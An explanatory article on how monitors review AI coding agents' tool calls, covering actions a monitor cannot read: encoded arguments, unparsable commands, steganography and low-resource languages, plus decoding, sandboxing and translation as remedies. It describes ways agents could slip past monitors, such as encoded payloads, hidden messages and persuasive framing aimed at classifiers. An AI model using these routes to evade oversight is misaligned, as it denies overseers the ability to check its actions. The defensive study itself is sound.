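# Should Overseers Refuse AI Agent Actions They Cannot Interpret?

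## How agent actions are checked, and four ways they can be unreadable

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a database. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. Because an agent's mistakes can take effect without a person acting on them, developers often have its proposed actions checked before the computer carries them out. The program, person or other AI model that does the checking is called a monitor.

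A monitor can judge an action only if it can tell what the action would do. Some actions come in a form the monitor can't interpret, so developers need a rule for handling them. Default refusal blocks an action unless the monitor can read it and finds it acceptable.

### From proposal to execution

An action is one tool call with all its arguments. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a call consists of a tool's name and a set of named values. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool with a single argument, the location "New York". A call has no effect until software around the model passes it to the server that does the work, and the monitor checks the call before it is passed on. Under the protocol, a person should always be able to deny a call, and applications should show that person the inputs beforehand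 so that private data is not sent out unnoticed.

Two of the main coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can now put a second model in that person's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the fixed order of Claude Code's checks. The user's own rules apply first. The software then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a separate model that approves or blocks each action before it runs. Codex starts in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent works freely inside the sandbox and requests approval to act outside it. A reviewer model then returns a decision with its reasons. If the reviewer denies the request, the agent must find a materially safer path or stop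 and ask the user.

In both designs many actions never meet the monitor at all, so a rule about unreadable actions would govern only those that do.

### Four decisions and two errors

A monitor can allow an action, refuse it, ask the agent to put it in another form, or escalate it, which means passing the decision to a stronger monitor or a person. ("Refusal" here always means the monitor's decision, never a model declining a user's request.)

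Claude Code's handling of one kind of delete command shows how asking for another form works. The classifier blocks a forced delete of a whole folder when the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation the classifier sees. Anthropic says this is because the classifier can't determine what the command would delete. The block clears if the user names the exact path or the agent resubmits the command with the path written out. The resubmitted command may delete just as much as the first, but the classifier can now assess what it would delete.

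Claude Code also escalates some commands to the user. Where the user approves actions by hand, a program first picks out shell commands that only read data and lets them run. Commands that the program cannot fully parse go to the user for approval, as does any command longer than 10,000 characters.

A monitor can err by blocking a harmless action (a wrong refusal, or false positive) or by letting a harmful one run (a miss, or false negative). Reducing one error usually increases the other, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this tradeoff. The classifier it describes has a fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked only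 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Default refusal makes the opposite tradeoff for actions the monitor cannot interpret, accepting more wrong refusals in return for fewer misses.

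Sometimes a monitor produces no verdict, for instance because its check times out. Claude Code then blocks the action, but shows the user a different message from the one for an action the classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI makes the same distinction in Codex, which sends the agent a message that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Similarly, when a monitor cannot interpret an action, the failure reveals a limit of the monitor and may reveal very little about the action.

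### An encoded configuration

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to put a new version of a web service on a test server. The agent asks to run a deployment tool. The monitor can read the tool's name and the server's address, but the last argument is a configuration written as an unbroken string of 2,000 letters and digits.

Such arguments are usually harmless. Encoding a block of settings keeps its quotation marks and line breaks from being misinterpreted on the command line, and some tools expect encoded input. If the scheme is base64, a common one that writes every three bytes as four characters, the string holds 1,500 bytes, roughly a page of memory limits, addresses and version numbers. A page of settings of the same length could instead open the server to the whole internet or send its passwords elsewhere. The two encoded strings would look alike to a monitor that does not decode them.

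Smaller versions of this occur in routine traffic. One sample call in the Model Context Protocol contains a string that looks like gibberish but decodes to the location, New York. The server issued the string a moment earlier, to be returned in the call.

### Four ways to be unreadable

The encoded configuration is an example of a reversible encoding. A monitor can nearly always tell that such an argument still needs decoding, because the string uses a restricted set of characters and contains no words. The exceptions are mostly short strings that look like ordinary names. An ordinary program can try to decode the string, and the monitor can then check whether the output is sensible text. Encrypted data will still look like noise, and the monitor can detect that too.

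Whether a monitor reports that it can't read a binary file or an unfamiliar format depends on the kind of monitor. A parser stops with an error when its input falls outside its grammar. For example, Claude Code's parser fails on a command that ends in "and" with nothing after it, and the user's allow rules then can't approve the command piece by piece. A language model has no such stopping point, so given the raw contents of a compiled program, it may produce a fluent description and a firm verdict, whether or not they are right. A developer who wants a reliable "could not read" signal should get it from the parser.

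Opaque identifiers are a similar but harmless case. A shopping tool might label a basket "bsk_a1b2c3". Only the server's records show what that label refers to, so decoding the label won't reveal it. The Model Context Protocol favours such identifiers because labels with visible structure encourage guessing. A monitor that refused every string without an evident meaning would block calls that follow the standard's advice.

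A monitor's poor grasp of a language is harder to notice. Suppose the agent is about to send an email in Amharic and the monitor is a model trained mostly on English. The monitor will return a yes or no just as it would for an English email, even if it has understood the subject but missed a negation. The developer therefore needs other evidence of the problem. A language detector can identify the Amharic, and earlier tests can measure how often the monitor errs in it, but neither can show whether the monitor misread this particular email.

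The last case is steganography, where text that anyone can read may hide a message. The choice of words in a polite status update could carry information to a reader who knows the scheme. A monitor would understand every sentence of the update and have no reason to report it as unreadable. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on why an overseer may struggle to judge the work of a less capable agent, explains that an agent can justify its solution to a sudoku, but cannot so easily show that a text hides nothing. The hidden message itself may be a short proof that a text is bad, but there is no short proof that a text is good. A rule of refusing whatever the monitor cannot read does not apply to such text, and a rule of refusing whatever might hide something would block nearly all prose.

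### Unreadable to whom

Whether an action is unreadable depends on the monitor. A person looking at an approval prompt cannot read the encoded configuration, but a ten-line program easily can.

What a monitor can see matters as much as its ability. Anthropic's engineers show their classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but remove the tool outputs, so that hostile text on a web page cannot steer it. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got that ID from a real query or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer sees relevant tool outputs and can make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore be able to interpret the same cancellation, but it is also exposed to any hostile text in those outputs. Anthropic has since given its classifier more information about some destructive commands. Before running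 a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work and shows the classifier the result, which makes the command easier to interpret.

Escalation therefore helps only if the next monitor can read the action better than the last one. A person may well understand odd syntax that a parser can't handle, but is much less likely to work through a command of more than 10,000 characters, which is what Claude Code's length rule sends them. People also miss dangerous commands that are short and legible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a practice environment and had little to lose, so people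 guarding their own projects may do better.

Unreadable reasoning is a separate problem from an unreadable action. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a monitor may be unable to see or follow it even when the action is clear, such as a command to delete a named file. An encoded configuration, on the other hand, remains unreadable until someone decodes it, even if the agent explains its contents in plain English, because the explanation could be false. For that reason, Anthropic keeps the agent's own prose away from the classifier, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues also treat behaviour and chain of thought as separate sources of evidence. They expect the foundations of current oversight to erode unless developers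 intervene.

### Two opposed positions

One side argues that approving an action nobody has read is not oversight. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes officers using AI-assisted targeting systems who approved outputs in as little as twenty seconds without examining the logic behind them. They were part of the process but did not control it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on being able to monitor and to intervene. A monitor who cannot read an action can still intervene, but has no basis for deciding whether to do so.

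The odds that an approved action is harmful equal the odds before the check, multiplied by the chance that the monitor approves a harmful action and divided by the chance that it approves a harmless one. If the monitor approves every string it cannot read, both chances are one for those strings, and its approval leaves the odds unchanged. The log still shows the action as checked, and somebody may later rely on it. Even if unreadable strings have been harmless so far, they may not stay that way, because once they pass freely, an agent with something to conceal, or an attacker who has hijacked one, has a reason to use them.

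The other side argues that these strings normally contain settings, identifiers and images, and that users tend to turn off strict checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. If dangerous actions are anywhere near that rare, a rule that blocks actions for their form will mostly stop legitimate work. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that approval friction harms security, because frustrated users switch to a mode in which the software enforces no limits. At Anthropic's last count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and for those users the realistic alternative to a lenient monitor is no monitor.

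Both cases are weaker than they first look. The seven denials measure how much the reviewer stopped, not how much was harmful, and Trębacz and colleagues did not count unreadable actions separately. The users who switched off their checks mostly did so to avoid prompts that halted all work until a person answered. An automatic refusal goes back to the agent instead, and at OpenAI the agent found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of these refusals.

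Under the argument from empty approval, an action is either fully readable or not readable at all. But in the deployment example, the monitor knows the tool, the server and the user's request, and each of these helps it estimate how likely the action is to be harmful, even if the configuration does not. The argument also shows only that such an approval is worth little, not that the benefits of refusing outweigh the drawbacks. The two sides do not need to argue about the encoded configuration until someone has tried to decode it.

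## Making an unreadable action readable before deciding

Ordinary software can often turn an unreadable action into one the monitor can judge, so that nobody has to refuse or allow it blindly. Some steps take almost no time and others take minutes, so it makes sense to start with the fastest. In the deployment example, decoding may provide enough information to decide, or it may reveal more to investigate.

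### Noticing that an argument did not parse

If a check confirms only that the tool exists, the arguments have the right names, and the configuration is a string, the deployment call will pass even though nobody knows what the string contains. To catch this, the developer has to specify what the string should contain, such as base64 text that decodes to a settings file with certain fields, and treat anything else as unparsed.

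The slogan of researchers in language-theoretic security, or LANGSEC, is "Full Recognition Before Processing!" *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, explains the method. A developer defines the acceptable input with a grammar, checks the whole input against it before using any part, and rejects whatever does not conform. Otherwise, a program that finds an error halfway through has already acted on the first half. The researchers examined 47 security bugs reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016, and estimated that a design without such input-handling faults would have averted 35 of them. The estimate comes from advocates of the method and concerns a software library, so it is weak evidence of how often agents' arguments cause trouble. But it suggests that careful programmers mishandle input even when the format is a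 public standard.

A failed parse should trigger a further check of its own. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If it contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex does not interpret it and matches the user's rules against the whole script as a single item. This prevents a rule that allows one harmless command from approving the rest of the script. But a rule that forbids a command also won't match if the command is inside an unsplit script, which leaves the sandbox and the reviewer to stop it.

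### Decoding

A program can decode the 2,000-character configuration into its 1,500 bytes almost instantly. The output may be a settings file or another encoded or compressed block. If it is another block, the program unpacks it, and repeats this until the result parses or the program reaches a limit. The developer should cap the number of layers and the size of the output, because a short compressed string can expand enough to fill a disk. The program should also use the encoding the tool expects rather than guess, because some ordinary words are valid base64 and decode to nonsense.

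Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how antivirus companies dealt with this problem over time. Their products first searched files for known malicious text. When malware authors began to assemble that text from pieces, the companies updated their products to join the pieces, and later to decode base64. Microsoft calls this approach fairly fragile, since programming languages offer many ways to represent and combine strings. When malware authors moved on to obfuscation the products could not undo, the companies wrote rules to detect the obfuscation itself, and these became the vast majority of detection rules for script-based malware.

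Those rules resemble default refusal because they block scripts by their form when the content can't be read. They stopped working where the disguise was so simple that many harmless scripts looked the same, because a rule against it would have raised too many false alarms.

Microsoft's alternative was AMSI, a Windows interface through which any application can have an antivirus product scan content. A script may unpack itself several times, but the engine that runs it must eventually receive plain code, and the application requests the scan at that moment. The deployment tool likewise has to decode the configuration to use it, so a developer could make the tool send the decoded settings to the monitor and wait for a verdict before applying them. The monitor would then not need to know the encoding. However, every tool would have to be built to do this. AMSI does not currently support Python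 or Perl, as Microsoft notes, and coding agents use Python constantly.

### Working out what will run

Suppose the decoding succeeds and the file is mostly memory limits and version numbers. One line uses a variable, TEST_NETWORK, for the addresses that may connect to the server, and another names a script to run at startup. The monitor can now read the whole file, but the file doesn't show who will be able to connect or what the script does. Software has to look up the variable's value and fetch the script's text.

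Anthropic tells its Claude Code classifier to judge an action by its real-world impact rather than by the text of the command. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the program. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if a Python script assembles a shell command, the classifier evaluates the assembled command. This is especially important because Claude Code allows most edits inside the project folder without review. If an agent writes a script there, the monitor may not be able to check it until the agent asks to run it.

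The same principle applies to actions that look trivial. Some public diagram and text-sharing services store a document inside the link, so posting the link in a message publishes the document. Anthropic has the classifier block such a post unless the user named the service. The effect can also be spread over several actions. Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)* describes sessions that let an antivirus product link separate scan requests and judge the fragments of one malicious program together.

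Sometimes the monitor can't tell what value an action will use, because another command will produce that value when the action runs. When a delete command gets its paths this way, Anthropic advises running the inner command first and then deleting the exact paths it prints. In the deployment example, the agent could look up TEST_NETWORK with a read-only command and write the addresses into the configuration. This takes one extra action and gives the monitor plain text to judge.

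### Simulating the action or running it in isolation

Suppose the startup script clears out an old folder whose name it computes as it runs. Whether that is safe depends on the name. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues describe SaSh, a system they built for such questions. It analyzes a shell script without running it, using placeholders that stand for every value a variable could have, and records the conditions that lead to each branch.

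Lazarek and colleagues' main example is a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a computer game platform. The script worked out which folder it was in and later deleted everything in that folder. If the first step failed, the folder's name was empty, and the script then deleted every file the user had permission to delete. SaSh follows both the successful and the failed branch and reports that the failed one leads to a deletion starting at the root of the file system. This takes 4.8 seconds on the full 450-line script. They also ran SaSh on 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts. It found 115 of them, 97 within one second, while the standard checking tool for shell scripts found 42.

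These were accidents, though, which SaSh is built to find. It assumes that commands succeed unless the script explicitly handles their failure, because almost any script could do damage in some strange environment and warning about all of them would be useless. Someone hiding a harmful effect could exploit that assumption. If SaSh finds nothing wrong with the startup script, a mistake is much less likely, but the developer has learned little about whether someone sabotaged it.

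The developer can also run the deployment on a throwaway copy of the test server, without real passwords or outside network access, and record which files change and which connections the server accepts. A trial run can reveal effects that nobody predicted from reading the code, but only those that occur in that run. A script that depends on the date, or that stops when it can't reach the network, may behave differently on the real server.

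Isolation is a more dependable limit on harm. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no network access by default. Anthropic says that the agent lists the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews the list together with the command, and approval gives only that command access to those hosts. If the classifier has misunderstood part of the command, the sandbox still blocks connections to any other host, but the command could still send the wrong data to an approved one.

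### Asking the agent to write it another way

If the software can't decode the configuration, the monitor can ask the agent to resubmit it, for example as plain text with named fields, and leave any encoding to the deployment software. Naming the format helps, because an agent told only to "make this readable" has to guess. For some of the delete commands it flags, Claude Code shows a message that identifies the command and explains how to rewrite it to pass the check.

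A request to resubmit an action in readable form needs different wording from a denial. OpenAI explains that after a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. That makes sense if the reviewer judged the action dangerous, but if nobody could read the action, the same instruction might discourage the resubmission the developer wants.

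The monitor should judge the new version as a new action. The agent may have changed something, by accident or on purpose, and the plain-text settings don't prove what the original string contained. A difference between the two versions matters much less if only the plain-text version can run.

### Run what was read

Decoding, resolving and resubmitting all produce a second version of the action. The system must execute that version and discard the original, because two programs can interpret the same data differently. Momot and colleagues call such a disagreement a parser differential. In the Android "Master Key" bugs, the component that verified an app package's signature read the ZIP archive differently from the component that installed it, so an attacker could have Android install contents it had never verified. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs. Researchers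 had earlier found more than 20 such disagreements in software that handles web certificates. An authority could certify an obscure site while a browser read the same certificate as belonging to a high-value one.

The same can happen with the deployment. If the monitor reads a decoded copy and the tool then receives the original string, the monitor may have approved something different from what the tool uses. To avoid this, the software should write the parsed settings out as new text, encode that text and pass it to the tool. Anything the parser dropped will then be missing from the deployment too. The worst likely outcome is a failed deployment, which is better than one that does something nobody reviewed.

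Rewriting is not always possible. If the configuration is digitally signed, any change will invalidate the signature. The developer then has to keep the original, check it with the tool's own parser, and limit the approval to those exact bytes.

Claude Code enforces part of this rule. Users can install hooks, small programs that may alter a tool call before it runs. If a hook changes the call after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code denies the call because, in Anthropic's words, the review "doesn't cover what would run". The agent can then issue the call again for a fresh review. Claude Code also doesn't automatically approve a command if the shell might interpret it differently from Claude Code's parser in a way that could hide a dangerous deletion.

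The rule also has to cover files and variables, because another process could edit the startup script or change the value of TEST_NETWORK between the check and the deployment. The system should save the script and the value that the monitor checked, and use those in the deployment.

A simple format makes this easier. Momot and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine in every case whether two parsers for complicated formats accept the same input, though one can for a simpler class, the deterministic context-free languages. Developers can keep JSON, a common text format for structured data, within that class, so it is a reasonable choice for resubmitted settings.

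### Why the agent's own description is weak evidence

Asking the agent what the string contains would be quicker, but the answer would barely change the odds that the action is harmful. Suppose the agent answers that the configuration sets memory limits and the address of a test database. An agent that had encoded those settings would write that, but so would one that had picked up the wrong file by mistake or was following instructions planted on a web page. The answer is therefore almost as likely when the action is harmful as when it is harmless.

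If the monitor is a language model, the agent's answer can even make the monitor's judgement worse. The agent could argue, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved the action. Anthropic's engineers tested alternatives before deciding to hide the agent's prose from their classifier. When they left in the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. They think a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. Since they added the messages and the outputs together, the test doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the agent's prose. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

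OpenAI's Codex reviewer, by contrast, sees the updates that the agent writes for the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. These updates may help explain why the agent needs a particular file or host, but they also give a mistaken or hijacked agent a chance to influence the reviewer.

The agent's statements are much more useful when software can check or enforce them. If the agent names the encoding it used, a program can try to decode the string that way, which will usually expose a false claim immediately. The list of hosts in Claude Code's sandbox works because the sandbox blocks any host that isn't on it, whatever the agent's reason for leaving that host out.

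Software can also collect the facts itself. Claude Code now checks whether the repository receiving the code is public or private, since the same upload can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. Anthropic made this change after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier then missed 7% of such attacks, down from 12%, mainly because it had more context of this kind.

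### Tools that leave no room for opaque input

A developer can also design the deployment tool to prevent this problem. The tool could take three arguments instead of one free-form configuration: a version chosen from a list of builds, a memory limit between 256 and 4,096 megabytes, and either "team" or "company" for who may connect. These arguments are typed, meaning that each accepts only one kind of value, within fixed limits. None accepts a 2,000-character string, so the software would reject one before the monitor saw it.

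Momot and colleagues recommend giving input no more expressive power than the job requires. One of their examples is the search engine Elasticsearch. Its developers let users write queries in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language, and tried to filter out the dangerous ones. The filter failed, and attackers could run any code on the server. They argue that a small query-only language would almost certainly have prevented this. Windows administrators can likewise put PowerShell, a scripting language, into a restricted mode that disables some features.

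For web access, Anthropic advises against rules that try to confine a general download command to one site by matching its text, because the agent can write the same request in several ways. It suggests blocking such commands and giving the agent a separate fetch tool that works only with approved domains. The fetch tool alone achieves little if the agent can still reach the network through the shell. The deployment tool would likewise achieve little if the agent could log in to the server and edit the settings directly.

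Typed tools are much less flexible than a shell. If a service needs a setting that the tool lacks, the agent must wait for a developer to add it. A job that takes one line in a shell may require several calls, or be impossible. Source code, which is most of what a coding agent produces, can't be reduced to a few fields. Users evidently value flexibility. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which in effect let it run any program. Code Mode, an optional feature of Claude Code, also favours flexibility. The agent writes a program that can make many tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once but not the calls inside it.

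Even a narrow call can have broad effects. A request to run a project's tests is short and clear, but the tests can contain any code, and the agent may have just edited them. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a narrow allow rule can let a destructive argument through without review, such as a script path that the rule's author did not anticipate. The monitor must therefore check what the tests or script will do.

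### Where conversion fails

The decoded configuration might contain a block of passwords that only the test server can decrypt. Encrypting them is good practice, but it means the monitor can't read them. If the decryption happens on a machine the developer controls, the developer can sometimes run the check there. For example, a password-protected Office document can get past a scan of the file, but any macro inside it still has to run in Office. According to Microsoft, Office logs the macro's calls to the system, halts the macro at a high-risk call and has the antivirus product check whether it is malicious. By then, the earlier calls have already taken effect. If an agent uploads an encrypted archive to someone else's server, the developer can't check the contents after decryption, so the monitor has to judge the upload by its destination, its size and any information it has about where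 the data came from.

SaSh treats compiled programs as opaque and relies on short specifications of what each one does. A theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice shows that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, but a method can still work on many programs and report "unknown" for the rest. When a monitor can't interpret a program, it can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the program's maker published. A match shows that the file is the maker's program, so the developer only has to decide whether to trust the maker.

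Other effects depend on later events. The configuration could tell the server to download new settings from a web address every night. Even if the settings at that address are harmless today, nobody can review tomorrow's yet. Claude Code handles an easier version of this problem, in which the harmful instruction is already in the text. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks a code change that would send secrets outside the repository when an automated build runs it, even if nothing triggers the build yet. The developer would have to forbid the nightly download or check the settings each time they arrive.

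The time and computing power required limit all of these methods. Momot and colleagues quote the computer scientist James Morris, who observed in 1973 that checking the form of the input before every operation would often take more effort than the useful work. Anthropic offers a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, and acknowledges that it trades speed for coverage. A trial run takes longer still. In the OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewer. If each of those needed a one-minute trial run, the trials would take 12 hours. If decoding and looking up variables left only 5% of them unclear, the trials would take 36 minutes. The 5% is hypothetical, and a developer would need to measure the real share before deciding how many trial runs to do.

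## Languages the monitor handles poorly

The steps that worked for the encoded configuration don't help when the agent tries to email a customer in Amharic, a language the monitor handles poorly. There is nothing to decode, no parser reports an error, and the agent can't resubmit the email in English because the customer reads Amharic. The monitor will still return a verdict, and the developer has to find out how much to trust it.

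### Why accuracy falls

Language models learn from text, and many languages have little of it online. FineWeb2, a large public collection of web pages, holds about 428 million documents in German but only 280,000 in Amharic, according to Meta's study *Translate, then Detect* (2025). *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) points out that models also split text in African languages into more tokens, the short pieces in which they process text, than the same text in English.

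Safety training is also mostly in English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested how well this training carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless English prompts, a difference that earlier research had linked to refusing. They then measured how much of that difference reappears in each of the four languages. Less than 10% reappeared in nearly every combination of model and language, though Swahili in a Llama model reached 27%. The models were small, and the test concerned requests made to them rather than actions they had to judge, but developers build many monitors from models of this kind.

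A monitor trained on few harmful examples in a language tends to miss harm there. If all its training examples in a language are harmful, it may flag harmless text just because it is in that language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a classifier for 46 languages, describes an early design that translated only the harmful half of the training data. The resulting classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

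In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22, including 16 versions of Grok, gave unsafe answers most often in English. The study concerns models' own refusals rather than monitors' judgments, but it is a reason to measure each monitor in each language instead of assuming that it works best in English.

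### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

A cautious developer might let the monitor decide when it is confident and escalate the rest. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested how well this works outside English. Their 25 models return a probability for each possible answer, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and software compares that probability with a threshold to decide whether to accept the answer. On matched questions in 14 languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. With a threshold that made 95% of the accepted English answers correct, only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were correct, even though fewer answers were accepted in Tamil.

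The loss also depended on the task. Compared with English, the models were about as good at identifying a text's topic but 9.8 points worse at judging whether one statement follows from another. A monitor could therefore recognise that the Amharic email is about a refund but miss a "not" that reverses its meaning.

Grimbly found a larger problem when seven older models answered exam questions in 16 African languages. In English, a correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 60% in the African languages and 50% by chance. To match their English error rate, the models could have answered only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Adjusting the scores to match measured accuracy did not raise that share, because it did not change how the answers ranked. The strongest current models would probably do better, but a developer who relies on escalation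 should check.

Part of the overconfidence may come from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that this tuning raises confidence in languages with little data without improving performance. Confident wording can also mislead a person reviewing the monitor's explanation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of GPT-4o's firmly worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

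The developer can instead use a separate language detector and set a threshold for each language. Du and colleagues needed about 500 labelled examples per language to bring accuracy back to almost 95%. But at 95% accuracy, the models could accept only 60% of their Tamil answers, compared with 85% of their English ones, so the developer needs a plan for the other 40% of Tamil answers.

### Requests, content and code

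One action can involve several languages. If a user asks in Amharic for the agent to delete a folder, the command is still ordinary shell code, and the monitor needs the Amharic only to tell whether the user wanted the deletion. If a user asks in English for an email in Amharic, the monitor can read the request, the recipient and the attachments, but may misread the message. (An agent may also switch languages in its reasoning, but that doesn't change what the action does.)

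Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, varied the language of the request and the language of the page separately for ten models that could fetch web pages. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in six other languages. Translating only the page did not consistently make the answers more harmful. These results concern the agent's own caution, and a monitor might behave differently.

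A harmless result can also be misleading. Nawal and colleagues required four small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, then audited the harmless answers. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In about half, the model cited trouble with the language or produced something unusable.

### Measured error rates

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) is the most direct test of monitors on agent actions. They gave 19 monitors 1,220 tool calls (868 safe, 352 unsafe) from simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and translated only the users' requests. The table applies the changes they measured to the English error rates of four monitors. Each cell gives the percentage of safe actions the monitor blocked, then the percentage of unsafe actions it missed.

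| Language of the request | Gemini 3.8 Flash | TS-Guard | Nemotron 3.5 30B | Nemotron Nano 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 / 2.3 | 7.1 / 10.8 | 33.8 / 2.3 | 17.2 / 46.0 |
| German | 1.2 / 2.3 | 10.7 / 13.4 | 38.5 / 2.3 | 16.5 / 49.1 |
| French | 1.2 / 2.3 | 8.1 / 11.7 | 33.9 / 2.9 | 16.0 / 50.5 |
| Turkish | 1.2 / 2.3 | 9.9 / 13.9 | 37.9 / 2.0 | 16.6 / 50.3 |
| Swahili | 1.2 / 2.3 | 4.9 / 11.4 | 33.0 / 2.0 | 16.2 / 49.7 |
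| Amharic | 1.2 / 2.3 | 8.9 / 10.5 | 38.8 / 0.6 | 15.8 / 53.4 |

Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe actions, while misses clearly increased only in models with fewer than 10 billion. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since the test has only 58 distinct requests. The effect on a single task can also be much larger than the average. TS-Guard, a model trained specifically to judge agent actions, blocked 12% of the steps in a task about finding a hotel in Paris when the request was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish.

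Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable because the other evidence on these tasks was enough without the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran Gemini without the request and got the same verdicts. The other evidence won't always be enough. Without users' messages, Anthropic's classifier blocked actions that the users had asked for.

This test doesn't cover the text of an Amharic email, because the tool calls stayed in English. The nearest evidence comes from tests on prompts and posts, where the text being judged is in another language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages, with 418 to 973 harmless statements and about 140 hateful ones per language. The hateful statements contained no slurs, so detecting them depended on their meaning. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, whose developers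 report coverage of 119 languages, flagged 26.2% of the harmless English statements and missed 8.6% of the hateful ones. In Arabic it flagged 28.7% and missed 63.4%. In Hindi written in Latin letters it flagged 19.9% and missed 77.1%, so a report that gave only the share of harmless statements flagged would make Hindi look like the best-served language.

Even a monitor trained on a language can handle it poorly. *PolyGuard* (2025) trained a classifier on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, including Arabic. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the classifier wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless statements in English and 69.0% in Arabic, and it missed 0.7% of harmful ones in English and 15.9% in Arabic. Both systems were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so a test on hate speech may exaggerate their errors.

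*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English and 68.5% in Indic languages, while the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. In Southeast Asian languages, it wrongly flagged 62.7% of harmless prompts and missed 8.7% of harmful ones. According to *SingGuard* (2026), several other classifiers have the opposite problem outside English, flagging so few unsafe prompts that their accuracy still looks high even though they miss much of the harm.

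### Translating first

A developer can translate the email and have the monitor judge the English version. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system that detects the language of a chat message, translates it if it isn't English, and passes the result to a safety model.

*Translate, then Detect* compared translating posts and comments before classifying them with classifying the originals, in 17 languages. Translating first worked better in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifier had been trained on a different kind of text, but in only three of seven when a classifier trained on the same kind of text was available. The benefit was smaller where the translation was poor and for languages with less text online, which need the most help. Grimbly found that translating the African exam questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points but closed only about a quarter of the gap in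 how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Neither study used agent actions, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger list translation as an untested remedy.

Translation loses some meaning. Slurs and taboos often have no equivalent in English, and people mix languages or misspell words on purpose. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses the terms "deleted toxicity" and "added toxicity" for abusive language that a translation drops or introduces. Deleted toxicity can cause the monitor to miss a harmful action, and added toxicity can cause it to refuse a harmless one. A translation model may also decline to translate harmful text. Because it may decline harmless text too, the developer should treat this as a missing verdict, just like a timeout.

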